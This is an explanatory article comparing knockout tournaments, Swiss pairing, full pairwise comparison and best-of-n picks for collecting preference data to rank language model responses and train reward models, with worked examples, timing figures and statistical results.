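# Knockout tournaments, Swiss pairing and full pairwise comparison for collecting preference data

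## What each way of collecting preferences asks of a rater

Preference data show which of two or more answers somebody judged better. In work on language models, the answers are usually responses a model has produced to the same prompt, and the person who judges them is called a rater. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the most common form, a list of triples that each contain a prompt, the response the rater preferred and the one the rater rejected. Some developers replace the rater with an LLM judge, a language model instructed to pick the better response.

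Developers use preference data for training and for ranking, and training often involves a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers build one. They add a small layer to a language model that turns its final internal state into a single number, then train it until preferred responses get higher numbers than rejected ones. The finished reward model can score responses no rater has read, so developers can use it to grade another model's output throughout training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a later method, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves.

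Ranking means finding out which models or responses are better. Lambert notes that when a chat application shows a user two responses side by side, its developer may use the choice to train future models or only to compare existing ones. Either way, the choice is relative, so the rater may prefer one response even when both are wrong.

With two responses to a prompt, there is only one pair to judge. With more, someone has to choose which pairs to give raters, because responses are much easier to generate than human judgments are to collect. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) describes the common practice as labelling either one pair per prompt or all of them, which leaves many options in between.

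### Four designs and eight responses

Suppose a model has written eight responses, A to H, to one prompt.

In full pairwise comparison, which sports organisers call a round-robin, a rater judges every pair of responses at least once. This takes at least $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons for $n$ responses, or 28 for eight. Counting each response's wins then gives a ranking, possibly with ties.

A knockout is a bracket in which the loser of each comparison drops out. With eight responses, the first round takes four comparisons, the second takes two and the final takes one, for a total of seven. In general, $n$ responses take $n-1$ comparisons, because every response except the winner loses exactly once. The second-best response can go out in the first round if it is drawn against the best. An organiser who already has an estimate of quality, such as a score from an older reward model, can use it for seeding,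 which means placing the strong responses so that they cannot meet early. Double elimination drops a response only after its second loss and takes 14 or 15 comparisons for eight responses. Every comparison in a bracket needs a winner, so the organiser has to either remove the "tie" button or have a rule for breaking ties.

The Swiss system, which chess players first used in Zürich in 1895, runs a fixed number of rounds and eliminates no items. Each round pairs items with similar records and avoids rematches. With eight responses, the first round's four comparisons produce four winners and four losers. In round two, winners meet winners and losers meet losers, which leaves two responses with two wins, four with one and two with none. After round three, one response has three wins, three have two, three have one and one has none. The three rounds take 12 comparisons, and each response appears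 in three.

Finally, a rater can see all eight responses together and pick the best one. This single judgment, called a best-of-$n$ pick, places the favourite above each of the other seven but leaves the order among those seven unknown. Ranking all eight takes longer but gives an answer for all 28 pairs.

| Design | Judgments for 8 / 32 responses | Texts on screen for 8 / 32 | Rounds in sequence for 8 / 32 |
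|---|---|---|---|
| Full pairwise comparison | 28 / 496 | 56 / 992 | 1 / 1 |
| Knockout | 7 / 31 | 14 / 62 | 3 / 5 |
| Swiss, three or five rounds | 12 / 80 | 24 / 160 | 3 / 5 |
| Best-of-$n$ pick | 1 / 1 | 8 / 32 | 1 / 1 |

The column for texts counts a response again each time it comes up.

### Judgments, reading and waiting

The number of judgments is a poor measure of the work. A best-of-32 pick, in the last row of the table, is one judgment but requires reading 32 texts. Repeated texts also make the work harder to measure. A rater who handles a whole bracket alone will skim the eventual winner the second and third time, but if each comparison goes to a different person, every rater reads both texts for the first time.

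In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers compared a language model's outputs on a set of legal tasks. For each task, a lawyer judged all three pairs among three outputs, at a median of 1.92 minutes per pair. Multiplying by a median gives only a rough estimate, but at that pace, for eight outputs, a knockout would take about 13 minutes, three Swiss rounds 23 minutes and full comparison 54 minutes. Full comparison of 32 outputs would take nearly 16 hours.

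Harder reading takes longer to judge. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), human annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long responses to a deliberately difficult question about a source document. At that rate, the 28 judgments in a full comparison of eight responses would take more than three hours. Raters also differ in speed. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), human annotators read pairs of roughly 500-word stories and rated them on six dimensions, and their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The slowest annotator therefore took about four times as long as the fastest, and a full comparison of eight likewise requires four times as many judgments as a knockout of eight.

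The best timing data for picks and rankings are for single words. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people recruited online either to choose the most positive word from a list or to rank the whole list. Both tasks also included marking words as positive or negative. Picking from $n$ words took about $4.01 + 0.63n$ seconds, and ranking them took about $-0.32 + 4.41n$ seconds. By these formulas, picking from eight words takes 9 seconds and ranking all eight takes 35 seconds. A knockout among the eight words would need seven picks between two words, taking 37 seconds in total.

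So for words, the single pick is about four times as fast as the knockout, and a complete ranking takes no longer than the knockout. These results don't carry over to long responses, because a word takes almost no time to read, whereas each extra 500-word response adds a minute or more. If reading took up all the rater's time, the pick's advantage would shrink to reading 8 texts instead of 14. A rater making a single pick would also have to remember the second text while reading the seventh.

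Comparisons also differ in difficulty, and designs that choose pairs to reduce the number of comparisons tend to choose hard ones. *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022) had human annotators order 50 medical images by the severity of their artifacts. A sorting procedure that used earlier answers needed 206 comparisons for one annotator and 211 for another, against 1,225 for every pair. But an expert annotator took 3.17 seconds per comparison under sorting and 1.23 under full comparison, probably because sorting keeps bringing similar images together. Sorting therefore cut the number of comparisons to about a sixth, but total time only to about two-fifths, from 25.10 minutes to 10.63. Swiss pairing should have some of the same effect, because it deliberately matches similar items.

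Knockouts and Swiss tournaments also involve waiting, because they use earlier answers to choose the next pair. Any scheme that does this is called adaptive pairing. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) defines a batch, or round, as a set of comparisons that an algorithm has to fix before any of their results come in. Full comparison and the single pick each fit in one batch. A knockout or a Swiss tournament of the usual length needs three batches for eight responses and five for 32. The knockout is a little more flexible, since a comparison can start as soon as the two that determine its pair have finished, while a Swiss round can't start until every comparison in the previous round has finished.

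The wait between tournament rounds depends on who is judging and where. One rater with live software can finish a whole bracket in a sitting, but a company that buys judgments from a vendor may wait much longer. Han and colleagues observe that teams often fix their comparisons in advance because coordinating human labelling is costly, and Lambert describes contracts under which the data arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. At one round per week, a five-round tournament would take up nearly all of such a contract.

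### From wins to scores

Wins and losses still have to become an order. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item $i$ a score $r_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Suppose A has a score of 2.1, B of 1.0 and C of −0.1. The difference between A and B is 1.1, so A beats B with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.1})$, about 0.75. B beats C with the same probability. The difference between A and C is 2.2, so A beats C with probability 0.90. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, because the probabilities depend only on differences. The model can also predict the result for A against C when nobody has compared them, as long as a chain of comparisons connects the two. A design with 7 or 12 comparisons can therefore provide estimates for the other pairs.

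Training a reward model uses the same formula. For each pair in the data, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.29 if the rater chose A over B and 1.39 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

In this example a rater picks B over A one time in four, although A has the higher score. Rater noise is this variation, which sometimes makes a rater prefer the response that is worse on the assumed true order. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) uses a similar model without scores, in which there is an unknown ranking and each comparison has its own unknown probability of agreeing with it.

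*Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that two reasonable raters may disagree, and that raters may favour a longer response or a confident wrong one. If half the raters want a short answer and half want a thorough one, the model will treat their disagreement as noise, and collecting more comparisons will not remove it.

A cycle is a set of preferences such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Noise alone produces cycles. With the three scores above, a rater who judges each pair once will give cyclic answers about 11% of the time, even though the true order is clear. A more troublesome kind of cycle is in the underlying probabilities, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time. Repeating the comparisons removes the cycles caused by noise but not this kind.

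Theorists often rule out the troublesome kind by assuming strong stochastic transitivity. In words: if one item ranks above another, it does at least as well against every opponent. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, write $M_{ik}$ for the probability that $i$ beats $k$. The condition is then that whenever $i$ ranks above $j$,

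$$M_{ik} \ge M_{jk} \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Setting $k = j$ shows why this rules out cycles in the probabilities. An item's probability of beating itself is defined as one half, so the higher item must beat the lower one at least half the time.

The Bradley–Terry model always meets this condition, but the condition allows much more than Bradley–Terry does. Shah and colleagues give the example of four cars, numbered from best to worst on both fuel economy and comfort. Buyers always choose the more economical car when the gap in economy is large, and otherwise go by comfort, with some noise. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8. If each car had a single score, the gap between 1 and 2 would have to be wider than the gap between 3 and 4. The gap between 1 and 3 would then have to be wider than the gap between 2 and 4. But car 1 beats car 3 with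 probability 7/8, while car 2 always beats car 4. No single score per car can produce these probabilities, even though the order of the cars is clear.

Raters could plausibly judge responses this way, going by accuracy when one response is plainly wrong and by style when neither is. Shah and colleagues also cite choice experiments whose data were inconsistent with the one-score models tested but usually consistent with strong stochastic transitivity.

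### Three aims

A developer needs different data depending on whether the goal is to find the best response, rank all the responses, or train a reward model to score new ones.

An error-free rater needs seven comparisons to find the best of eight responses, since each of the other seven has to lose at least once. Ordering all eight takes at least 16 comparisons in the worst case, because there are 40,320 possible orders and one comparison can be sure of ruling out no more than half of those that remain. Ordering 32 takes at least 118. A plain knockout therefore cannot guarantee a full order, and neither can three Swiss rounds with eight responses or five with 32. *Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparisons* (2023) gives the classical results that selecting an item from $n$ takes a number of comparisons proportional to $n$, and sorting takes a number proportional to $n \log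 n$. Both tasks take more comparisons when the answers are noisy, and the goal is less strict. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* requires only an item, or an order, that is close enough to right with a high enough probability.

A reward model must generalize to text outside the pairs that raters compared. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), which compares ways of choosing pairs, acknowledges that a better ranking of the compared items covers only the earlier stage of the work. For this purpose, Han and colleagues judge a set of comparisons by how good the trained model is, and the accuracy of any one ranking matters only as far as it improves that model.

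A budget of 28 judgments can cover every pair among eight responses to one prompt, or one pair on each of 28 prompts. Comparisons that share a prompt provide much of the same information, and Lambert explains that a reward model overfits if developers simply shuffle them into the dataset. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model whose raters ranked four to nine responses per prompt, it therefore kept all the pairs from each prompt in a single training batch and averaged their losses.

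## The case for comparing every pair

Statisticians made the case for full pairwise comparison long before anyone trained a language model on preferences. They wanted to rank things no instrument could measure, such as the taste of food. They showed people only a few samples at a time to limit sensory fatigue (Bradley, 1982, *Paired Comparisons*). A complete table of answers also let them check a judge's consistency, and in 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith devised a test that counts the cycles in such a table, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

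### The same opponents for every item

Bradley reports a consumer taste test of eight coffees that differed in brew strength, roast colour and brand. Tasters gave 26 judgments on each of the 28 pairs, so each coffee was compared 182 times. In the table, the coffees are labelled A to H, and a tied pair counts as half in the third column.

| Coffee | Wins out of 182 | Opponents beaten by a majority | Fitted Bradley–Terry score |
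|---|---|---|---|
| A | 114 | 7 | 0.46 |
| C | 104 | 6 | 0.26 |
| F | 102 | 4 | 0.22 |
| B | 92 | 4 | 0.02 |
| D | 85 | 2.5 | −0.12 |
| H | 83 | 3 | −0.16 |
| E | 77 | 1.5 | −0.28 |
| G | 71 | 0 | −0.40 |

Statisticians call this experiment balanced because every pair is judged the same number of times. No coffee's total can be the result of an easy draw. The best coffee has a slight advantage because it never faces itself, but this only widens its lead.

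Bradley's other main example, a taste test of four versions of a product, shows how ranking by raw wins can mislead when some pairs are compared more often than others. The first version won 66 comparisons, which would rank it second, ahead of the third with 56 and the fourth with 45, yet its Bradley–Terry score is the lowest of the four. It had taken part in 251 comparisons, 140 of them against the strongest version, while the third and fourth had taken part in fewer than 120 each.

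Balance also makes the scores about equally precise. When the items are fairly close in quality, the error in each estimate depends almost entirely on the number of items and the number of judgments per pair. By Bradley's formula, the difference between any two coffees' scores has a standard error of about 0.20. The gap between A and G is more than four standard errors, so it is well established, but the gap between C and F is only a fifth of a standard error.

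Full comparison spreads precision evenly across the pairs, but a single pass provides little of it. With one judgment on each of the 28 pairs, the standard error of the difference between two scores rises to about 1.0. Two responses would then need scores about 2 apart before the data could reliably separate them, a gap at which the better one wins 88% of the time.

### Why counting wins is enough

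The usual way to fit the Bradley–Terry model is to choose the scores that make the observed answers most probable. This leads to one equation per item. If item $i$ has $w_i$ wins and meets item $j$ in $m_{ij}$ comparisons, then

$$w_i = \sum_{j \ne i} m_{ij}\, P(i \text{ beats } j).$$

The fitted scores therefore have to predict exactly as many wins in total for each item as it had. For coffee A, the scores in the table predict 14.3 wins against C (the actual number was 15), 14.6 against F (14), 15.8 against B (15), 16.6 against D (16), 16.9 against H (16), 17.6 against E (19) and 18.2 against G (19). The predicted and actual wins both add up to 114.

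The equation uses only an item's total and its schedule, so it makes no difference which opponents the item beat. Statisticians call the totals a sufficient statistic, meaning that the rest of the data add no information about the scores. In a balanced experiment, all the $m_{ij}$ are equal, and the right-hand side increases with the item's score. Ranking by wins then gives the same order as ranking by score, without the need to fit the model.

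Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, explain why this property belongs to Bradley–Terry in particular. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Reversing all three results leaves every total unchanged, so if totals are sufficient, the cycle must be equally probable in both directions. With the scores of 2.1, 1.0 and −0.1 from the earlier example, each direction has a probability of about 5.6%. If this equality holds for every three items, the probabilities must follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

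Real preferences may not follow that formula. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore drop it and define an item's score as its probability of beating an item drawn at random from the whole set. They prove that counting wins finds the top $k$ of $n$ items, with a probability of error of at most $1/n^{14}$, whenever the scores of items $k$ and $k+1$ differ by at least

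$$8\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{nr}},$$

where $r$ is the number of judgments per pair. If the 8 becomes 1/7, no method can keep its error rate below one in seven in every case. Counting wins is therefore as good as any method up to a constant factor, but the constant is large. For eight items and a gap of 0.1, the guarantee requires about 1,660 judgments on every pair. The result also holds for a random sample of pairs, as long as the average number of judgments per pair is the same. It supports choosing pairs without regard to earlier answers more than it supports covering all of them.

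### Borda and Copeland counts

Two ways of counting wins are common when each pair has several judgments. The Borda count, in the table's second column, is an item's total number of wins. The Copeland count, in the third column, gives an item one point for each opponent it beats by a majority and half a point for each tie. With one judgment per pair, the two counts are identical. Shah and Wainwright call total wins the Copeland count, and note that their method is a special case of Borda's.

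The two counts rank the coffees differently. F had ten more wins than B, but they tie on the Copeland count, partly because B beat F by 14 to 12. H had fewer wins than D but a higher Copeland count. The counts differ because Copeland ignores the margin of victory, which *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking* (2025) identifies as its main drawback. The paper's remedy is to treat close results as draws. If every 14 to 12 result counts as a draw, F rises to 5.5 points, level with C, while B stays on 4. So a few tasters' choices, or a small change in the rule, can greatly change a coffee's position.

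Copeland's method has the advantage of always ranking an item first if it beats every other item by a majority. Under Borda, that item can lose to one that beats the weak items by larger margins. Bradley–Terry always gives the same order as Borda when every pair is compared equally often.

In 1983 Stephen Goddard objected to ranking by wins in round-robins and proposed an alternative. *Rankings from Round-Robin Tournaments*, a reply published two years later, argues that Goddard's own criterion of fairness is open to the same objections, and that a general class of models of competition leads to ranking by wins.

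### Choosing the pairs in advance

Full comparison fits in one batch, so an organiser can shuffle all the pairs, send them to any number of raters at once, and balance the order in which items appear. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), an LLM judge sees every pair of responses twice, with the order swapped the second time, so eight responses take 56 judgments. A response gets a point if the judge picks it both times, and each gets half a point if the judge changes its pick. Sports schedulers balance home and away games for a similar reason. *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* reviews round-robin schedules that also even out carry-over effects from one game to the next.

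A fixed schedule also makes the results easier to analyse, since the choice of pairs contains no information about the scores. In *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, Hamilton and Tawn (2024) simulated judgments of 100 items, with 20 comparisons per item, and tried four ways of correcting bias in the estimated scores. All four worked well when the pairs were random, but only one worked well under Swiss pairing.

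### Full comparison as the reference

Researchers now use full comparison to test designs that need fewer comparisons. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges compare every pair among 22 language models on 750 prompts, which took 173,250 comparisons per judge. They used each judge's full ranking as the standard for evaluating a popular shortcut, which compares every model with only one fixed opponent, called the anchor. The shortcut takes about a tenth as many comparisons.

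With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation between the shortcut's ranking and the full one ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 (1 would mean identical orders), depending on which model was the anchor. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model. It beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those results could not help rank the others. Full comparison avoids this risk because every model meets strong, middling and weak opponents.

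A gold standard of this kind is still only the judge's opinion. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) ran a round-robin of 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and compared the ranking with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on human votes. The correlation, on the same measure, was 0.68 for the best of three ways of fitting the scores.

Comparing every pair helps little if the judge is bad at comparing, and some LLM judges choose better when they score each response separately. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini tried to pick the best of four responses to each of 100 prompts. Its picks recovered 26% of the gain from perfect selection when it scored each response separately, but only 12% when it judged all six pairs, which also used 2.4 times as many tokens. GPT-5 did much better on 40 prompts, but it also did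 worse with pairs, recovering 69% compared with 80% for separate scores.

### Planned subsets of pairs

The main objection to full comparison is the number of comparisons it requires, which roughly quadruples when the number of items doubles. Many of the answers are also predictable. Laureti, Mathiesen and Zhang, in *Selection by pairwise comparisons with limited resources* (2004), object that round-robins treat all comparisons as equally useful, although earlier results can make some outcomes nearly certain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information from a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first item wins, so a pair that splits 90 to 10 provides only about a third as much information as an even one. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959) concedes that a balanced experiment may require more comparisons than necessary when the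 aim is only to find the best item.

Defenders of balance reply that an organiser can leave out pairs according to a plan. The idea comes from agricultural statistics. Yates (1936), in *Incomplete Randomized Blocks*, arranged six items in ten groups of three so that each pair of items appeared together in exactly two groups. A developer could use the same plan to show raters three responses at a time. When raters see only two at a time, this strict balance requires comparing every pair, so a design that omits some pairs can be only partly balanced.

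The statistician H. A. David, in *The Structure of Cyclic Paired-Comparison Designs* (1963), starts from two minimum conditions that Kendall had proposed. Every item must appear equally often, and the comparisons must link all the items, so that they don't split into two groups that never meet. David's plans meet both conditions by placing the items around a circle. For eight responses, one such plan compares each response with its two neighbours and the one directly opposite:

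- A–E, B–F, C–G, D–H
- A–B, C–D, E–F, G–H
- B–C, D–E, F–G, H–A

This takes 12 comparisons, the same number as three Swiss rounds, but all 12 can be run at the same time. A 16-comparison plan pairs each of A, C, E and G with each of B, D, F and H. David rates plans by efficiency, meaning precision per comparison relative to the full design. Multiplying efficiency by the number of comparisons gives total precision, as in this table of the best circular plan of each size for eight items.

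| Comparisons | Appearances per item | Efficiency per comparison | Total precision, relative to all 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.583 | 17% |
| 12 | 3 | 0.853 | 37% |
| 16 | 4 | 0.942 | 54% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.950 | 68% |
| 24 | 6 | 0.980 | 84% |
| 28 | 7 | 1 | 100% |

A developer who can collect only 16 comparisons per prompt therefore loses little by skipping the other 12, beyond the precision lost by making fewer comparisons. The choice of pairs also matters. Comparing each item with those one and two places away in a circular ordering takes 16 comparisons too, but has an efficiency of 0.887.

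Leaving out pairs does reintroduce some luck. If A, C, E and G are the four best responses and the rater makes no mistakes, the 16-comparison plan gives each of them four wins and the others none, so the data don't show the order within either half. With randomly assigned labels, this split has a 1-in-35 chance of occurring. Full comparison with an error-free rater always recovers the whole order.

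Raw win counts are also less fair when competitors face different opponents, so the organiser needs a method that accounts for who faced whom, such as Bradley–Terry. *A Least Squares Solution for Paired Comparisons with Incomplete Data* (1955) offered another, intended to cut large experiments to a feasible size. David and Andrews (1993), in *Nonparametric Methods of Ranking from Paired Comparisons*, describe an extension of the win count to unbalanced experiments.

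### Repeated round-robins among survivors

If only the best item matters, an organiser can compare every pair, drop the weakest items and then compare every pair among those that remain. Laureti and colleagues estimate how many comparisons this takes for $N$ items whose quality is spread evenly.

Suppose the best $N_k$ items survive $k$ round-robins. They occupy only the top $N_k/N$ of the range, so the typical gap $\epsilon$ between a survivor's chances of beating and losing to another shrinks in proportion to $N_k/N$. After $\nu$ comparisons, two survivors' points differ by about $\nu\epsilon$, with a random error of about $\sqrt{\nu}$. This difference exceeds the error only when $\nu$ reaches about $1/\epsilon^2$, which is proportional to $(N/N_k)^2$. Laureti and colleagues add another factor of $N/N_k$ because each survivor has fewer opponents left.

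Elimination therefore slows as the field narrows. In their solution, $N_k$ falls in proportion to $N/\sqrt{k}$, so a single winner remains after a number of round-robins proportional to $N^2$. Round-robin $k$ takes about $N_k^2/2$ comparisons, which is proportional to $N^2/k$. Adding these up gives a total proportional to $N^2 \log N$.

That is more than the $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons in a single round-robin, but one round-robin cannot reliably separate the closest items. Without elimination, Shah and Wainwright's guarantee would require a total number of comparisons proportional to $N^3 \log N$ when neighbouring scores are about $1/N$ apart.

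For eight responses, the $(N/N_k)^2$ rule gives one judgment to each of the 28 pairs, four to each of the six pairs among the best four, and 16 to the last pair. This comes to 68 judgments, compared with 448 for judging every pair 16 times. But the best response can be eliminated after only seven judgments, and the judging now has to be done in three batches.

Laureti and colleagues present this hybrid mainly as a baseline to improve on. In their simulations, one item beat every other with a fixed probability of 0.55 or 0.60, and the rest were evenly matched. Repeated round-robins needed more comparisons to find that item than either of two methods that used earlier results to decide what to compare or keep. However, the method that needed the fewest comparisons required the win probabilities in advance.

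## The case for knockout tournaments

If a developer generates eight responses to a prompt and shows the user only the best one, the order of the other seven doesn't matter. Yet full comparison makes 28 comparisons, and 21 of them are between responses other than the best. A knockout makes only four such comparisons, and each eliminates a response that could still have been the best.

In a bracket, raters also never have to compare two responses whose order their earlier answers already imply. Whenever two of the eight responses meet, they have the same number of wins and no opponents in common, so the earlier answers give no reason to favour either. Whichever wins, the result rules out exactly half of the orders that were still possible. The seven comparisons cut the 40,320 possible orders to 315, and no other choice of seven can guarantee fewer.

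This argument assumes that the rater makes no mistakes. The best of eight responses has to win three comparisons in a row, and a mistake in any of them eliminates it. The risk depends on how often the rater makes mistakes, but repeating each comparison reduces it.

### The Knockout algorithm

*Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* describes a bracket with repeated comparisons and proves how many it needs. The algorithm, called Knockout, has three steps:

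1. Pair the remaining items at random.
2. Compare each pair repeatedly, until one item is clearly ahead or the budget for that pair runs out. The item with more wins advances.
3. Start again with the winners, allowing more repetitions per pair than in the previous round.

The organiser chooses two numbers in advance, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. An item is good enough to win if its chance of beating the best item is at least $1/2 - \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an item that beats the best one 42% of the time is good enough, but one that beats it 35% of the time is not. The number $\delta$ is the largest acceptable probability that the winner isn't good enough.

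For a single pair, "clearly ahead" has an exact meaning. After $r$ comparisons, the algorithm calculates a margin of error,

$$\hat c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2r}\ln\frac{4r^2}{\delta}},$$

and stops once the leader's share of wins exceeds $1/2 + \hat c - \epsilon$. At that point the leader's true chance of winning is very probably above $1/2 - \epsilon$, even if it has been lucky so far. The budget is $\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$ comparisons, which is 150 when both numbers are 0.1. If the same item wins every time, the algorithm stops after 13.

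For the whole bracket, the number of comparisons is at most of order

$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Doubling the number of items doubles this figure, halving $\epsilon$ quadruples it, and cutting $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles it. A lower bound from *Computing with Noisy Information* (1994), by Uriel Feige and colleagues, implies that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The paper's method assumes a known minimum gap between any two items, and it never finishes if two items are exactly equal. Knockout doesn't have this problem because it can return either item when two are that close.

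### Why the losses add up to no more than ε

Each round of a noisy bracket may lose the best remaining item. Knockout therefore gives round $i$ its own allowance,

$$\epsilon_i = \frac{c\,\epsilon}{2^{i/3}}, \qquad c = 2^{1/3} - 1 \approx 0.26,$$

and a failure probability of $\delta/2^i$. These replace $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ in that round's budget.

In each round, the best remaining item faces a random opponent. If its chance of winning each comparison is at least $1/2 + \epsilon_i$, the budget is large enough for it to advance with probability at least $1 - \delta/2^i$. When it advances, the best remaining item is unchanged. If its chance is lower, the opponent may well advance instead, but the best survivor is then at least as good as that opponent. By strong stochastic transitivity, the eliminated item's advantage over the best survivor is no greater than its advantage over the opponent,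 which is less than $\epsilon_i$.

Only one comparison in each round has to go right, however many pairs there are, so mistakes in the other pairs don't affect this argument.

The allowances form a series that adds up to $\epsilon$:

$$\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + \epsilon_3 + \cdots = c\,\epsilon\left(2^{-1/3} + 2^{-2/3} + 2^{-1} + \cdots\right) = c\,\epsilon \cdot \frac{1}{c} = \epsilon.$$

The failure probabilities $\delta/2$, $\delta/4$, $\delta/8$ and so on likewise add up to no more than $\delta$.

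Adding the losses requires a second assumption, the stochastic triangle inequality. If A beats B with probability $1/2 + x$ and B beats C with probability $1/2 + y$, then A beats C with probability at most $1/2 + x + y$. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this inequality. In the earlier example, A beat B and B beat C with probability 0.75 each, and A beat C with probability 0.90, which is below the limit of 1.

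Real raters might break this rule. Suppose B has slightly more errors than A, and C slightly more than B. Raters who barely notice small differences might choose A over B and B over C 55% of the time, but A over C 90% of the time. A bracket could then pick B over A in one round and C over B in the next, losing 5 percentage points each time, and finish with a response that loses to A 90% of the time. Without any assumptions about the probabilities, finding the best item can take a number of comparisons proportional to $n^2$, which removes the bracket's advantage over full comparison.

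The total number of comparisons stays low because the number of pairs halves each round, while the number of comparisons per pair grows only by a factor of about 1.6, plus a small amount for the stricter failure probability. Each pair in a later round is therefore compared more times, but the round as a whole doesn't need more comparisons.

The constants are large, however. With eight responses and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both set to 0.1, the budgets for Knockout's rounds add up to about 48,700 comparisons. Dividing $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ equally among the three rounds gives the same guarantee with at most 12,900. At these settings, Knockout's increasing schedule doesn't need fewer comparisons than the equal split until there are about 128 items. Collecting even 12,900 judgments on one prompt is impractical, so the theorem is better evidence for how the number of comparisons grows with the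 size of the bracket than for how many a small bracket needs.

The paper also tests Knockout with simulated comparisons in which the better item always had a 60% chance of winning. Knockout used fewer comparisons than the rival algorithms for sets of 7 to 500 items. Another simulation used ten items and a model that violates the triangle inequality. Knockout found the best item in every run at eight of the nine settings. At the ninth, where the top two items were almost equal, it returned the second best in 10 of 100 runs.

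### Byes, seeding and double elimination

When the number of responses isn't a power of two, some need a bye, which advances them without a comparison. Byes leave the total at $n-1$ comparisons, but they make the draw less fair, because a response with a bye has one fewer chance to lose.

The timing of byes matters too. In *Knockout LLM Assessment*, Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025) give a bye whenever an odd number of answers remains. With five answers, that means one bye in the first round and another in the second. If the draw is random, the same answer gets both byes one time in three and reaches the final without being compared with any other answer. Giving three byes in the first round and none later ensures that both finalists have won at least once.

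If the organiser already has a score for every response, seeding requires no extra comparisons. In the usual bracket for eight, the first seed meets the eighth, the fourth meets the fifth, the second meets the seventh and the third meets the sixth, so the top two seeds can meet only in the final. In a random draw, the best two responses have a three in seven chance of being in the same half.

If the rater makes no errors, seeding doesn't change the winner, but it keeps the best response from knocking out the second-best early. If the rater makes errors, seeding also helps the best response by giving it easier opponents at first, provided the scores used for seeding are accurate. If those scores come from an older reward model that overrates long responses, the long responses get the easier opponents instead. Developers use seeding in training, for example in the bracket of the ArenaRL method.

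In double elimination, a response moves to a losers' bracket after its first loss, and the winner of that bracket is compared with the only unbeaten response in the final. If the unbeaten response loses, the two are compared once more. Eight responses require 14 or 15 comparisons over six or seven rounds, instead of the three rounds in single elimination.

The best response can now survive one wrong answer. An error-free rater is also certain to identify the second-best response, because it loses only to the best and then wins the losers' bracket. An organiser with a similar budget could keep the plain bracket and show each pair to two raters, adding a third if they disagree. That takes between 14 and 21 judgments and no more than three rounds of pairings.

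### Brackets with LLM judges

Some developers have a model attempt a problem several times, then use a bracket with LLM judges to choose which attempt to keep. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, ran knockouts among eight answers to each problem. Usually five LLM judges voted on each comparison. Each judge assessed one aspect, such as logical soundness or factual accuracy, and saw the pair in both orders.

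Guan and Du tested answers from three models on two sets of competition mathematics problems, one set of difficult multiple-choice questions and two chess tasks. They compared the bracket with three alternatives: taking the most common answer, taking the one a reward model scored highest, and having the same aspect judges approve or reject each answer separately. The bracket came first in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. On the chess task that required completing a legal move, using answers from GPT-5.2, the bracket was right on 70% of problems and separate approval was right on 62%.

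The bracket explains only part of this result. Guan and Du also ran it with a general judge that chose the better solution. GPT-5.2's result on the legal-move task was 59.33% with one vote per comparison and 61.67% with five votes from the same judge, about the same as separate approval. Repeating the question therefore helped much less than asking about different aspects. Knockout's guarantee assumes that repeated votes are independent, but an LLM judge that misreads an answer once may well misread it again.

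An appendix compares tournament formats on the two chess tasks. The second task was to find the best move, which a chess engine scored in pawns, with higher scores being better.

| Format | Comparisons | Legal move, GPT-5.2 | Legal move, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best move, GPT-5.2 | Best move, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single elimination | 7 | 70.00% | 98.67% | 1.982 | 0.166 |
| Double elimination | 14–15 | 72.33% | 99.00% | 1.905 | 0.194 |
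| Swiss, three rounds | 12 | 70.33% | 98.00% | 1.940 | 0.173 |
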